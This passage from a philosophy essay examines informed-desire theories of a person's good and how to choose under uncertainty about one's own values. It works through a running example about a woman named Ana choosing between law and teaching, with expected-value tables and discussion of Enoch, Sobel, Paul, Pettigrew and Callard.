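Murphy compares this with a complaint about Rawls, who derived principles of justice from an agreement that imaginary people would make. Ronald Dworkin and others asked why such an agreement should bind real people who never made it. Similarly, Ana never appointed Ana-Plus to speak for her. The comparison has limits, because a person's good does not have to bind her as a contract does.

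Railton's version of the adviser partly answers the objection. This adviser considers what she would want in the tactless woman's place, where she would lack the empathy and might not mind her friends' discomfort. But she might be horrified at the thought of becoming so unfeeling, just as a very clever adviser might dread becoming less clever.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the adviser more directly. Rosati says that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu would reply that a timid man who admires courage has that admiration among his motives, so his adviser starts with it as well as his timidity. This seems right. Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information causes are beneficial, so the adviser keeps her authority. That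 is harder to accept, because a subjectivist who calls the changes beneficial needs a standard to judge them by. If the standard is the changed person's approval, a new recruit to a cult could defend his conversion in the same way. If it is the person's approval before the change, some people would not give it.

Norlin suggests a smaller repair, which is to define full information as everything a person is *capable* of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept this account. It would keep the adviser much closer to the person she advises, but it would leave out facts that the person cannot learn but that still affect her good. A villager in 1700 could not have learned that her well carried cholera, and the water was bad for her all the same. Rosati was apparently not looking for a repair, and later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

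Perhaps the best answer is that a person must be able to come to care about her good, but need not care about it yet. Ana might feel nothing for teaching today and love it after a year, so it would be strange to deny that it could be good for her now. But if she taught for ten years and never cared about any part of it, it would be almost as strange to insist that it had been good for her. A sensible adviser would therefore consider what Ana could come to care about as the person she is, and set aside whatever Ana-Plus cares about only because she has lived a thousand other lives. This keeps the connection Rosati wanted, but someone has to decide which changes would leave Ana the person she is.

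### Two intuitions that come apart

Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) begins with cases in which more information obviously improves a desire. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a certain man hanged stops wanting it after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

Loeb thinks two intuitions make theories that give authority to a fully informed self's wishes attractive. The first is that what is good for a person should be able to motivate her. The second is that a better-informed person can better judge what is good. Loeb argues that no single account can satisfy both.

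A man who is about to take poison without knowing it already wants to live and lacks only one fact, so telling him that fact helps him get what he wants. But suppose that Ana needs an operation, and her surgeon offers to show her a film of every stage. Watching it would leave her better informed, and quite possibly too frightened to go ahead. If her good depends on what she would want in that frightened state, watching the film makes the operation no longer good for her. An account of informed desire could require her to take in the film without being frightened, but then her motives have to change to fit the verdict that the operation is good for her, and it is no longer clear that the verdict comes from her motives.

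Sobel would say that the motivational intuition requires less than this. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that was not "intolerably alienating", and Sobel thinks it is enough that the good would engage her actual concerns if she understood it better. Visitors to a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody finds it threatening to act on the preferences they would form after hearing the answer. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes. These examples ease the conflict in ordinary cases. But visitors ask people whose tastes they expect to be like their own, and a being who remembers every life Ana could lead may not be much like her.

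Zhuang finds a similar conflict in Railton's account and also raises a problem about knowledge. Observers who know all the ordinary facts about David, the traveller near the music festival, may still be unable to say whether his idealised self would want him to go. If only the idealised David can tell, Zhuang argues, then what is good for David depends on a personal desire that nobody has explained, and the account is circular. People feel sure of what Lonnie-Plus would want only because they share Lonnie's interest in health, so they can guess correctly without relying on the account.

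This shows that Railton's definition is often useless for predicting what someone's adviser would say, but not that it is circular. Zhuang considers the reply that a fact can exist without anyone knowing it, and answers that David's good would then depend on what he *thinks* is good. But it would depend only on what he would want, and a cat can want things without any opinion about what is good for it.

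### Enoch's watch

These critics all doubt that the adviser can determine what is good for a person. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should want any adviser to determine this.

Enoch's example is a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace her watch's battery, because a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But suppose that whatever the watch showed was the correct time *because* the watch showed it. Then nobody could make it more accurate, and replacing the battery for that reason would be pointless. Enoch thinks that subjectivists face the same problem when they idealise desires. An objectivist can say that informing Ana makes her desires a better guide to what is good for her. A subjectivist cannot give that reason for informing her, because he thinks that her desires make things good for her.

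Enoch considers other reasons a subjectivist might give, which Sobel sets out in his reply. One is that idealised accounts give the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that many theories could be built to give the same verdicts, so a good theory needs something more in its favour. Another comes from Lewis, who noted that people ordinarily decide whether a thing is good by trying to imagine it fully, and trust their desires more once they have. Enoch answers that ordinary people believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value, and that this belief best explains why they take such care.

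A subjectivist might then say that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and that he is offering an improved concept that keeps the parts worth keeping. Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against such a view. This is a large concession because, as Sobel observes, Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all offered their accounts in roughly that spirit.

Enoch also thinks that subjectivists have a natural reason to favour *actual* desires. Railton wants a person's good to suit her, and she is the actual person, not her adviser. But a theory based on actual desires is plainly wrong about petrol and milk, so on Enoch's account subjectivists patch it by idealising. This corrects the verdicts but leaves the theory without a rationale, so they have to choose between the two.

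### Sobel's reply

Sobel agrees that idealising is meant to get certain facts right, but says these are facts about what the options are like. Suppose a company wants to know which ice cream flavour someone likes best. It has her clean her palate between samples, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. It can do all this without any idea which flavour ought to win, and even under double-blind conditions. These steps give her accurate information about how each flavour tastes, but they do not bring her closer to a fact about her favourite that holds regardless of what she prefers.

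Sobel applies this to larger choices with the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, though they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Sobel says that, in a sense, she does not want *this* marriage, because she is attracted to a marriage she has falsely imagined. Subjectivists think that people benefit from getting what they want, so they have good reason to ask whether what people get is what they wanted. On this view, subjectivism itself justifies the appeal to a perfect forecast.

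He also rejects the claim that subjectivists should start from all of a person's actual desires. An addict's desires would include a craving that he hates and regards as foreign to him, and counting that craving would be an odd way to ensure that his good doesn't alienate him.

Sobel's reply did not persuade Enoch. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returns to philosophers who hold that people's responses constitute the facts about value, yet count only some of those responses. He still has room to object, because Sobel's reply justifies less idealisation than these accounts use. The reply works well for desires that rest on a mistake. The woman's desire to marry is a desire for something she won't get, and a subjectivist can discount it without relying on objectivist claims.

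But Sobel also wants to say that pineapple would be good for someone who has never tasted it and has no wish to. She has no desire that misrepresents pineapple, so the perfect forecast gives her a new desire rather than correcting an old one. The subjectivist still has to explain why a desire she doesn't have should make anything good for her. The natural explanation is that she would enjoy it, but that seems to make enjoyment good whatever she wants. Sobel could answer that she already has the taste for pineapple as a disposition, and that subjectivists should never have limited themselves to desires people feel at the moment. This seems to me defensible for tastes, but less so for ambitions that a person would form only after years in a different life.

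The impatient Ana, who cares little about distant years, is an even harder case for Sobel, because her desire for law involves no mistake about law. His rationale supports neither Rawls's rule about distant years nor Sidgwick's harmony with reason, so he cannot use it to correct her.

On the standard account of colour, which Norlin uses as a model for these theories, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. People give daylight more authority than moonlight without supposing that daylight reveals a further yellowness behind the look of things. This helps the subjectivist somewhat, because it shows that relying on selected responses isn't always a sign of hidden objectivism. But shoppers and painters broadly agree about which light to use, because daylight shows differences that moonlight hides. People agree much less about which frame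 of mind Ana should be in when she weighs a good year now against a bad one later.

### Doing without the adviser

Murphy takes the problems with advisers as a reason not to idealise desires at all, and defends a theory on which a person's actual desires count. Zhuang cites Eden Lin as another philosopher who thinks idealisation is unnecessary.

Such a theory needs to deal with Lonnie, who wants milk that will make him sick. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, counts only a person's actual intrinsic desires, meaning her desires for things for their own sake. Lonnie intrinsically desires to feel better, and he wants the milk only because he thinks it will help. Clear liquids will make him feel better. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is evidence that she had no intrinsic desire for it. This view needs no ideal adviser, and the facts matter only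 because they determine whether a person gets what she already wants.

Enoch says Hubin faces the same challenge, since Hubin too lets some desires count and not others. This seems unfair to Hubin. A man who drinks petrol believing it is gin gets nothing he wanted, and we don't need a theory of value to see why his desire for the contents of the glass shouldn't count in favour of drinking them.

The more serious problem with the view is that it gives no reason to choose the pineapple, or the festival if David has never cared for music. It also has trouble with people who have learned to want too little. If one of the widows near Calcutta really had stopped wanting better health, even for its own sake, then better health would have been good for her only so far as it served something else she wanted. On this view, a man who has slid into a life of eating and dozing, and no longer wants anything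 else, is doing very well. Philosophers turned to informed desire partly because of cases like these, and they all become problems again once the adviser is dropped.

### Too many ideal selves

The discussion so far has assumed a single Ana-Plus. But Ana likes arguing cases, grows fond of pupils and badly wants quiet evenings, and full information might lead her to build her values around any one of these. Each of the resulting Anas would know all the facts and make no mistakes in reasoning, yet each might regard the others' lives as a waste. Subjectivists often seem well placed to say which option is best for a person, since they can ask which one she wants most. They lose that advantage if idealisation produces several selves who want different things.

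An obvious remedy is to pick the ideal self who keeps most of the actual Ana's values, but this requires deciding whether to compare ideal selves by how many of her values they keep, how strong those values are or how long she has held them. It is also unclear why closeness to the actual Ana should matter. The reason for idealising was that her present wants may rest on ignorance, and favouring the ideal self most like her gives those wants special weight again.

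The ideal selves might vote. Suppose they rank Ana's three options as follows:

| Ideal self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around argument | Law | Teaching | Office job |
| Built around pupils | Teaching | Office job | Law |
| Built around quiet | Office job | Law | Teaching |

Two of the three prefer law to teaching, two prefer teaching to the office job, and two prefer the office job to law, so every option loses to another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, ends in a tie, with three points for each option. With more selves or finer rankings, some voting method would probably produce a winner. But Ana couldn't carry out the count, and she might reasonably be unmoved by the result, since the selves in the majority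 could have voted for opposite reasons.

Another proposal gives the decision back to Ana. Her good is what one of her ideal selves wants for her, namely the one the actual Ana would choose if she knew about all of them. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, using its own judgement to look after Ana's interests rather than simply carrying out her present wishes. A critic may object that this gives power to the person whose ignorance caused the problem. A supporter can answer that all the candidates are fully informed, so Ana cannot pick a foolish one, and that people already deliberate a little like this when they choose a role model or turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them. Ana also cannot simply do as she likes afterwards. If she commits herself to the lawyer in spring and starts to live as the teacher in summer, her commitment is now a fact about her, and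 only a self who has taken it into account still qualifies as ideal.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now.

This is partly right, and it fits the case in which Ana had no preference until she made up her mind. But as a definition of her good, the trustee proposal runs into Sobel's problem again. To choose among her ideal selves, Ana has to be aware of them all and have some grasp of what living as each would be like, which requires most of the complete view that no single mind seemed able to hold. If her grasp is poorer, the glamour her parents gave to law may decide her choice, and idealising will have achieved very little.

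### Defining the good and looking for it

If Ana had a reliable record of everything Ana-Plus wants for her, some of these difficulties would disappear. Zhuang's observers would no longer have to guess, and nobody would need to learn by Lonnie's slow trial and error. Objections of this kind show that people cannot consult the definition directly, which its defenders never denied. They do not refute it as a claim about what a person's good is.

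Sobel's first kiss, Rosati's chameleon, Velleman's recordings and the quarrelling ideal selves are more serious, because they suggest that there may be no single set of wishes a fully informed self would have. Together they defeat the claim that full information always settles what is good for a person. A weaker definition survives, on which something is good for Ana if she would want it for herself under *every* acceptable way of informing her. This rules out petrol, and probably the miserable marriage, but it may well not settle whether law or teaching would be better for her.

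Ana could also read the record and ask why it should make anything good for her. Rosati's and Enoch's objections are strongest here. Sobel has a good answer when the record corrects a desire that was based on a false belief. But when it contains desires she has never had, or repeats her own impatience, a subjectivist needs a standard for which changes in her count as improvements. If that standard doesn't come from her desires, the subjectivist has conceded a good deal to the objectivist.

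The objectivist loses much less, because he uses Ana's informed preference as evidence, as one uses a watch to tell the time, and evidence can be valuable even when it is incomplete or its source is imperfect. Another month in the law office is therefore worth considering on either view, although she may still be unsure afterwards how much the two careers matter to her.

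## How should people choose when they are unsure what they value?

Suppose Ana learned everything she needed to know about hours, pay and marking during her weeks in the law office. She believes law would give her more security and teaching would give her more independence in how she works. She still can't decide, because she doesn't know which she cares about more. This *preference uncertainty* makes expected value hard to calculate, because Ana can estimate the probability of each outcome but isn't sure how much she values it.

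### Can people be unsure of their own preferences?

*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that Ana can't always learn what she prefers by looking into her own mind. Suppose that at twenty she plainly cares more about security, that at thirty she plainly cares more about independence, and that the balance shifts by a tiny amount each day. She can't notice one day's shift. But if she always knew her own preferences, she would have to notice a difference on the day her preference changed. So on some days she ought to be unsure. The argument comes from Timothy Williamson, who used it to show that people can fail to know even whether they feel cold. The paper needs only the weaker conclusion that doubt is sometimes reasonable.

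This doesn't quite cover Ana, who suspects that one of her concerns is much stronger than the other but doesn't know which. Near the tipping point, the two concerns are almost equally strong, so it hardly matters which one guides the choice. Another point in the paper fits Ana better. Even if preferences are only dispositions to choose, as revealed preference theory holds, a person can be unsure what she would choose. Ana has never had to give up a steady income to keep her freedom, and she can't find out by introspection whether she would, just as she can't find out that way whether she would be brave in a fire.

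### Peterson on having no preference yet

Peterson (2007), in *Om velighet* ("On Indecision"), doubts that there is a hidden preference to find. He imagines himself at the bar of a Cambridge pub, unable to choose between Coca-Cola and Fanta. He has drunk both many times, and knowing everything about them wouldn't help. The economist Robert Sugden would say that Peterson is in a "taste state" that favours one of the drinks, but doesn't know which. Peterson objects that nobody could ever observe such a state. If his indecision lasts, the state stays hidden, and if it ends, his preference may have changed. Indecision also comes in degrees. Peterson is less undecided between Coca-Cola and Pepsi than between Coca-Cola and Fanta, but a taste state has to favour one drink or the other. A believer in taste states can answer that Peterson is more confident about one state than about another, an explanation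 he finds possible but needlessly complicated.

He proposes instead that not knowing what one wants is not knowing what one will choose. On this view no fact settles which drink he prefers, but there is a probability that he will order each. He is like two people at once, with different tastes, and the probability of each choice gives the weight of the matching taste. Suppose the probability that he will choose Fanta is 0.7. One of his tastes puts Fanta at 10 and Coca-Cola at 6, and the other puts them at 5 and 7. Then:

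Fanta: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

Coca-Cola: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

If he orders the Coca-Cola, he has some reason to be dissatisfied with his choice.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't have probabilities for their own choices. The usual way to measure someone's probabilities is to offer her bets, but a person who bets on her own choice can win by making it. Peterson replies that the stakes can be too small to affect what she does, just as warming a cold thermometer first can keep it from chilling the coffee much. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* also defends such probabilities.

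Peterson's account has more trouble with people who know what they will choose but not what they value. Suppose Ana is certain that she will go into law because she can't face disappointing her parents. By Peterson's measure she isn't undecided, and the ranking that favours law gets all the weight, yet Ana would say that she still has no idea what she wants. Hidden preferences are also easier to observe than Peterson thinks. If Ana tosses a coin and feels dismayed when it lands on law, that is some evidence of a preference she had before the toss. It isn't proof, since the toss may have changed her mind, but we rarely have proof of what anyone thinks or feels.

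Peterson is probably right about the drinks, and perhaps about some careers. Averaging isn't the only possible response when nothing settles the matter. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* proposes that a rational person settle the question arbitrarily and then let that decision constrain her later choices. Ana could arbitrarily decide that security is what matters, but then she couldn't turn down a pension next year for the sake of independence. This would keep her choices consistent, though it seems reckless if one of the two concerns might turn out to matter far more to her than the other.

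### Averaging over what Ana might value

According to *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Ana should treat uncertainty about her values exactly as she treats uncertainty about the world. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to caring most about security and 0.4 to caring most about independence, and values the two careers as follows:

| | Security matters most (0.6) | Independence matters most (0.4) | Expected value |
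|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Teaching | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

The last column is the usual expected value, except that the probabilities are now for what Ana cares about:

EV(option) = P(security) × V(option, if security) + P(independence) × V(option, if independence)

If the careers are risky, each value in the table is already an average over possible outcomes. The paper therefore calls the final figure, which is slightly higher for law, an *expected* expected value.

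Under a simpler rule, Ana would act on whichever value she thinks more probable. That gives the same answer here, but it ignores how much is at stake. If teaching were worth 9.5 to an Ana who cares about security, she would still choose law under this rule. She would risk losing five points if she cares about independence, to gain half a point if she cares about security. The paper makes a similar point about Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child. If her more probable preference would be weak and her less probable one strong, following the more probable one may be a mistake.

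The table also shows what it would be worth for Ana to find out first. If she could learn for certain what she cares about before choosing, she would take law in the first case and teaching in the second:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8

This is 2.0 more than the 6.8 she expects from choosing law now, so she should accept any delay that lowers her expected value by less than 2.0, if she would know the answer at the end of it. Weaker evidence is worth less. If a term of supply teaching would point to the right answer eight times out of ten, whichever answer was right, she would follow its result and her expected value would be 7.92, a gain of about 1.1. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is worth having if it could change the decision. But information is seldom free, and Ana's savings will run out and somebody else may take the job, so she also has to decide when to stop looking, which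 economists study as *search theory*.

### Two rankings on different scales

Now double both numbers in the independence column, so that law is worth 4 there and teaching 14. Neither ranking has changed. An Ana who knew that she cared most about independence would make all the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. But the averages are now:

Law: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

Teaching: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.2

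Teaching wins easily. Deriving numbers from gambles can't determine which column is right, because it fixes how the gaps within one scale compare with each other but leaves the unit open, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The zero of each scale doesn't matter here, because adding the same amount to both numbers in a column doesn't change the gap between them. The choice of unit, however, can easily change the result. In the original table, law leads by 4 points if security matters most, and teaching leads by 5 if independence does. Weighted by their probabilities, these leads are worth 2.4 and 2.0, so stretching the second scale by a fifth would produce a tie.

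Economists face this problem when they compare people, since it is hard to say whether Ana's headache is worse than her brother's. Here both scales belong to Ana, but she can't tell from that how many points on one are worth a point on the other.

One remedy is to rescale each value so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. With only two options, law is then worth 1 and teaching 0 if security matters most, and the reverse if independence does, so law averages 0.6 and teaching 0.4. But Ana would have got the same result by acting on her more probable value. The remedy discards the information about stakes that made averaging attractive. It also makes the answer depend on which other options are included, because adding a third career that Ana would hate only if independence mattered most narrows the gap between law and teaching on the independence scale but not on the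 security scale.

*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* suggests that the problem may be smaller within one person than between two, since Ana considers all her options from a single standpoint. She can compare the mistake of becoming a lawyer when she cares most about independence with the mistake of becoming a teacher when she cares most about security. If the first would justify slightly more disappointment than the second, that supports the 5 and the 4. The paper relates this to a proposal by Jacob Ross, who holds that attitudes such as disappointment can be more or less warranted, depending on how much value is at stake.

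This is a sensible way to think about it, and most people probably do something similar. But to separate law from teaching, Ana would need to measure imagined disappointment to within a fifth, and she can't be that exact. Even an agreed scale wouldn't settle everything. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* sets out four ways of taking an expectation over competing valuations, which differ in their attitude to risk and can evaluate the same options differently. For example, if Ana dislikes gambles because she cares about security, she still has to decide whether she should also dislike gambling on what she values.

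Ana may have more than one acceptable choice. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, hold that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to *permissible* preferences. If Ana could reasonably weigh the two scales in several ways, and law comes out ahead on some and teaching on others, she may take either career. The view still rules out an option that does worse than some rival on every reasonable weighing.

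### Makins on whose desires enter the calculation

Philosophers have discussed the scale problem most in connection with moral uncertainty, where someone doesn't know which moral theory is true. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. He assigns a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory on which donating to an effective malaria charity has a value of 1,000 and giving to his family has a value of 10. He assigns 0.6 to a theory on which the donation has a value of 40 and the gift 60. The probability-weighted averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so he should donate, even though he thinks the theory that favors his family is more likely to be true.

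The impartial theory determines his choice because its numbers are so large, and it would do so even if he gave it a probability of only 0.03. Philosophers call this *swamping*. Other theories have no numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying but don't specify how bad it is compared with coveting, so someone who thinks they may be true can't include them in the calculation.

Makins thinks that all these difficulties come from asking how much value each *theory* assigns to an option. Decision theory is supposed to tell people how to pursue their own ends, and it normally works with their own desires. So the winner should ask how much *he* would want to make the donation, supposing that the impartial theory is true. His answer may reflect a compromise between morality and his own interests. Makins writes the value to be maximised as:

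ED(A) = Σ d(A|T) × P(T)

Here d(A|T) is how much the person desires option A on the supposition that theory T is true. Suppose the winner would desire the donation to degree 50 and the gift to degree 30 if the impartial theory were true, and that his desires would match the other theory's numbers if that theory were true. The donation then gets 44 and the gift 48, so he should help his family. These desires are on one scale because one person has them all. He can also suppose that lying is absolutely wrong and notice how much he would still want to spare a friend's feelings, so the Commandments are no longer a problem.

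Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things, so it makes no sense to compare how much she wants one thing under one supposition with how much she wants another under a different one. Makins replies that people make such comparisons constantly. Bradley himself mentions wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny and not if it rains. People also compare probabilities across suppositions, such as whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. Makins's reply seems right, at least for ordinary cases.

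A drawback of avoiding swamping in this way is that the winner may care rather little about morality. Makins accepts this, and says that such a person may deserve moral criticism without being irrational about means. Someone who thinks that a moral judgement necessarily overrides every other motive will object that the winner's desires would have to follow the numbers the theory assigns after all. Makins answers that a person with this view has little reason to complain when a high-stakes theory determines what he does.

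The proposal is harder to apply to Ana. The lottery winner can know how much he cares about being moral and be unsure only what morality requires. Ana is unsure how much she cares, so she doesn't know the desires that Makins would have her use. She can still ask a version of his question, which is how much she now wants to be a lawyer, supposing that she cares most about independence. Her answers would be on a single scale, because she gives them all from her present standpoint. But she may not be good at imagining caring about something more than she has ever noticed caring about it.

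### Keeping both careers open

A person who knew all her tastes in advance would judge a menu by the dish she liked best, and adding a dish she would never order wouldn't improve it. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who may value having more options. Such a person ranks sets of options from which she will later pick one. She never ranks a set below a smaller set it contains, and she may rank two sets combined above either alone. Kreps proved that we can describe her choices as those of someone uncertain about her future tastes, so preferring a larger menu needn't be a sign of confusion.

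Ana's original numbers show why. Suppose she is choosing a course of study now and will know what she cares about by the time she finishes. A course that leads only to law is worth 6.8, and one that leads only to teaching is worth 6.4. For a course that qualifies her for both, she takes the better career in each case and averages:

Value of a menu = Σ P(values) × value of the best option on the menu, given those values

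This again comes to 8.8, because keeping both careers open until she knows has the same effect as finding out first. She should be willing to give up as much as 2.0 for the broader course, even if she expects to end up in law.

Kreps's model says only that a person chooses *as if* she were uncertain, and it has its own version of the scale problem. Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard models can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. Suppose one version of Ana has the doubled numbers and gives security a probability of 0.6 and independence 0.4, while another has the original numbers and gives security 3/7 and independence 4/7. Both would rank every course of study the same way. Neither a friend nor a machine could tell from Ana's ranking whether she thinks independence is likely to matter or thinks it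 would matter a great deal.

Ahn and Sarver (2013) showed how to separate the probabilities from the strengths by also looking at what people later pick from the menu. If Ana could make the final choice many times, how often she picked teaching would reveal the probabilities, and her ranking of the menus would then reveal the strengths. The method assumes that she correctly anticipates her later choices, though they also describe a person who completely overlooks some of her future tastes. It works better for choices people make often, such as what to have for lunch, than for careers, which few people choose more than two or three times.

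A larger menu can also be worse. A smoker trying to stop may prefer a house with no cigarettes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes want to restrict their own options. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) also allows for this, and tries to identify the kind of flexibility that is still clearly beneficial. In its model, a person expects private information about the state of the world before she chooses, and her tastes needn't be uncertain. The difference between uncertainty about tastes and uncertainty about the world matters to the dispute between subjectivists and objectivists. A subjectivist would say that Ana keeps teaching open because she may turn out to want it, and an objectivist could explain the same choice of course by saying that she expects to learn how good teaching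 is.

### Experiences nobody can imagine beforehand

All these calculations assume that Ana's choice won't affect what she values. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* makes this assumption explicitly. The assumption is often false. For example, ten years of legal practice might well make her care more about security.

The American philosopher L. A. Paul started a large debate about such choices. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can't know what it is like until she has it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child is often both. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* begins with the natural way to decide whether to become a parent, which is to imagine what it would be like. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one would be like for her. So she can't give that outcome a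 value, and without a value she can't work out which choice has the higher expected value. Paul concludes that a decision based on imagining parenthood isn't rational, whether it is to have a child or to remain childless.

L. A. Paul objects to one way of deciding to have a child, but she says in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the lesson is "not that the decision to have a child can never be made rationally" (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*). People sometimes take her to have said that nobody can make this decision rationally. A summary she wrote with Kieran Healy encourages this reading by calling the decision "a leap of faith, not a carefully calibrated rational choice". *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), a blog post, quotes this line and argues that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

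*Expecting the Unexpected* answers that a person can estimate how much she would value an experience without knowing exactly what it is like. New experiences resemble old ones, and partial knowledge is often enough for her to assign probabilities to how desirable she would find them. Suppose Ana has helped to bring up a nephew and has talked to many parents whose temperament and circumstances are like hers. She gives 0.7 to valuing parenthood at 12 and 0.3 to valuing it at 3, and she puts a life without children at 8:

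Having a child: 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3

Not having one: 8

This is the method Ana used for security and independence, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a formal version of it. Paul replies that facts about other parents are too general to show how Ana in particular would respond. Paul also thinks an authentic choice has to draw on what a person can imagine for herself, which Ana would give up by relying on statistics.

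The reply about coarse evidence shows only that Ana should spread her probabilities widely. She can still assign them, as people often do on poor evidence, and nobody needs to know what burning to death is like to avoid it. So *Expecting the Unexpected* seems right that these decisions pose no special difficulty for decision theory. Paul's point about authenticity is better. A woman who had a child only because a survey said that women like her were glad they did would seem to have left herself out of the decision. But listening to one's sister isn't much like obeying a survey, and Ana can imagine the outcome as best she can and correct that picture with what other people tell her.

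The unknown part of the experience may also matter too little to change the decision. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli argue in *Transformative Decisions* (2018) that people weigh several things when they choose, such as money and what a partner wants. If the known considerations favour one option strongly enough, that option is better however the experience turns out. This doesn't help people for whom the experience is most of what is at stake.

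Paul proposes that people should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. That desire is a reason for some choices, and probably for many people's decision to move abroad, but it can't be enough by itself. Losing a leg would also lead to such discoveries, and people rule it out because they have a fair idea that they wouldn't like it.

### Past, present and future selves

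Even if Ana could predict her new values perfectly, she would have to decide whether they should count now. Yoaav Isaacs holds that she should use only her present values. This view is simple, but it has the odd result that a man of thirty who despises golf could reasonably save less for retirement because he expects to spend it playing golf. On the other hand, if later approval were enough, a man who slid into a life of eating and dozing, and never regretted it, would have chosen well.

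Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes a middle course. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like a group that has to decide together, and gives each a weight. Suppose that Ana dreamed of being a lawyer when she was eighteen, that she now leans toward teaching, and that whichever career she enters, she will come to value it highly. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the result is:

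| | Past self (0.1) | Present self (0.6) | Future self in that career (0.3) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Teaching | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6.9 |

Ana should teach. If she swapped the weights she gives her present and future selves, law would score 7.7 and teaching 7.2. If she is also unsure how her values will change, she can average over her possible future selves too.

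The choice therefore depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone puts few limits on them. He suggests that a past self who made sacrifices for Ana's education may have a claim on her, and that a future self counts for more if memories, beliefs and values connect it closely to the present one. This deals with the man who takes to eating and dozing, because his later self shares hardly any of his present values and would get little weight. But it would also give little weight to the future self of a selfish man who is about to become kind, or of a bored teenager who will one day love mathematics. Closeness to the present self doesn't distinguish getting better from getting worse, and the earlier proposal to choose the ideal self nearest to the actual Ana failed for much the same reason.

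Pettigrew's method also requires a common scale for selves who may be decades apart. Ana might compare two disappointments she imagines today, but she can hardly ask her eighteen-year-old self how an 8 for law at that age compares with a 9 at fifty. Still, the method is better than using present values alone, because it lets the man of thirty recognise that his older self has some claim on his savings.

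### Callard on aspiring to a value

Paul and Pettigrew both describe a person choosing at a single moment. In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire new values gradually, by working at it. Her best-known example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. She doesn't value it yet, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake during a long symphony. She can't give a music lover's reason for taking the class, but she isn't there merely for the chocolate or the grade. She would think something had gone wrong if she finished with a good grade and no love of music.

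Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't fully grasp. They combine something that moves her now, such as admiration for her teacher or the hope of impressing someone, with a value she expects to understand later. The student knows that her present reasons are inadequate, and she treats her boredom as a flaw in her listening rather than evidence against the symphony. Callard contrasts her with a merely ambitious person, who pursues more of something whose value he thinks he already understands.

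A critic may say that this can't be rational. If the new value follows from the student's old ones, she isn't acquiring a new value, and if it doesn't, she has no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that the student treats the person she is trying to become as the authority on whether the effort makes sense. Her later self will be able to say what was good about the music, and her present self has begun, imperfectly, to understand it.

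This describes something people really do that the tables above leave out. But a recruit to a cult also treats his doubts as defects and trusts that he will understand later. Callard can give the objectivist's answer that the student is coming to see a value that is really there, whereas the recruit isn't. A subjectivist has to find the difference in how the two change, for instance in whether they can hear criticism and leave when they like.

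Callard's account also qualifies the advice to keep options open. When choosing drinks or courses of study, Ana does best to try things with little commitment and postpone the decision. An aspirant can't always do that, because people can appreciate some goods only after putting a lot of time and effort into them. Ana might learn only superficial facts about teaching from a month of supply work, such as how noisy children are. To learn whether she could love the work, she may have to do it seriously for a year or two, and if she spends her evenings preparing for law school, she may not find out.

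## Does reflection improve people's preferences?

Most of the advice to Ana so far assumes that reflection will lead her to want better things, or at least to want them more sensibly. Economists and psychologists have tested this by asking people to reconsider their choices or explain why they liked what they chose. The experiments have mostly used lotteries and jam, which differ greatly from a choice of career, but they show what some people do when they reflect.

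### Savage's second thoughts

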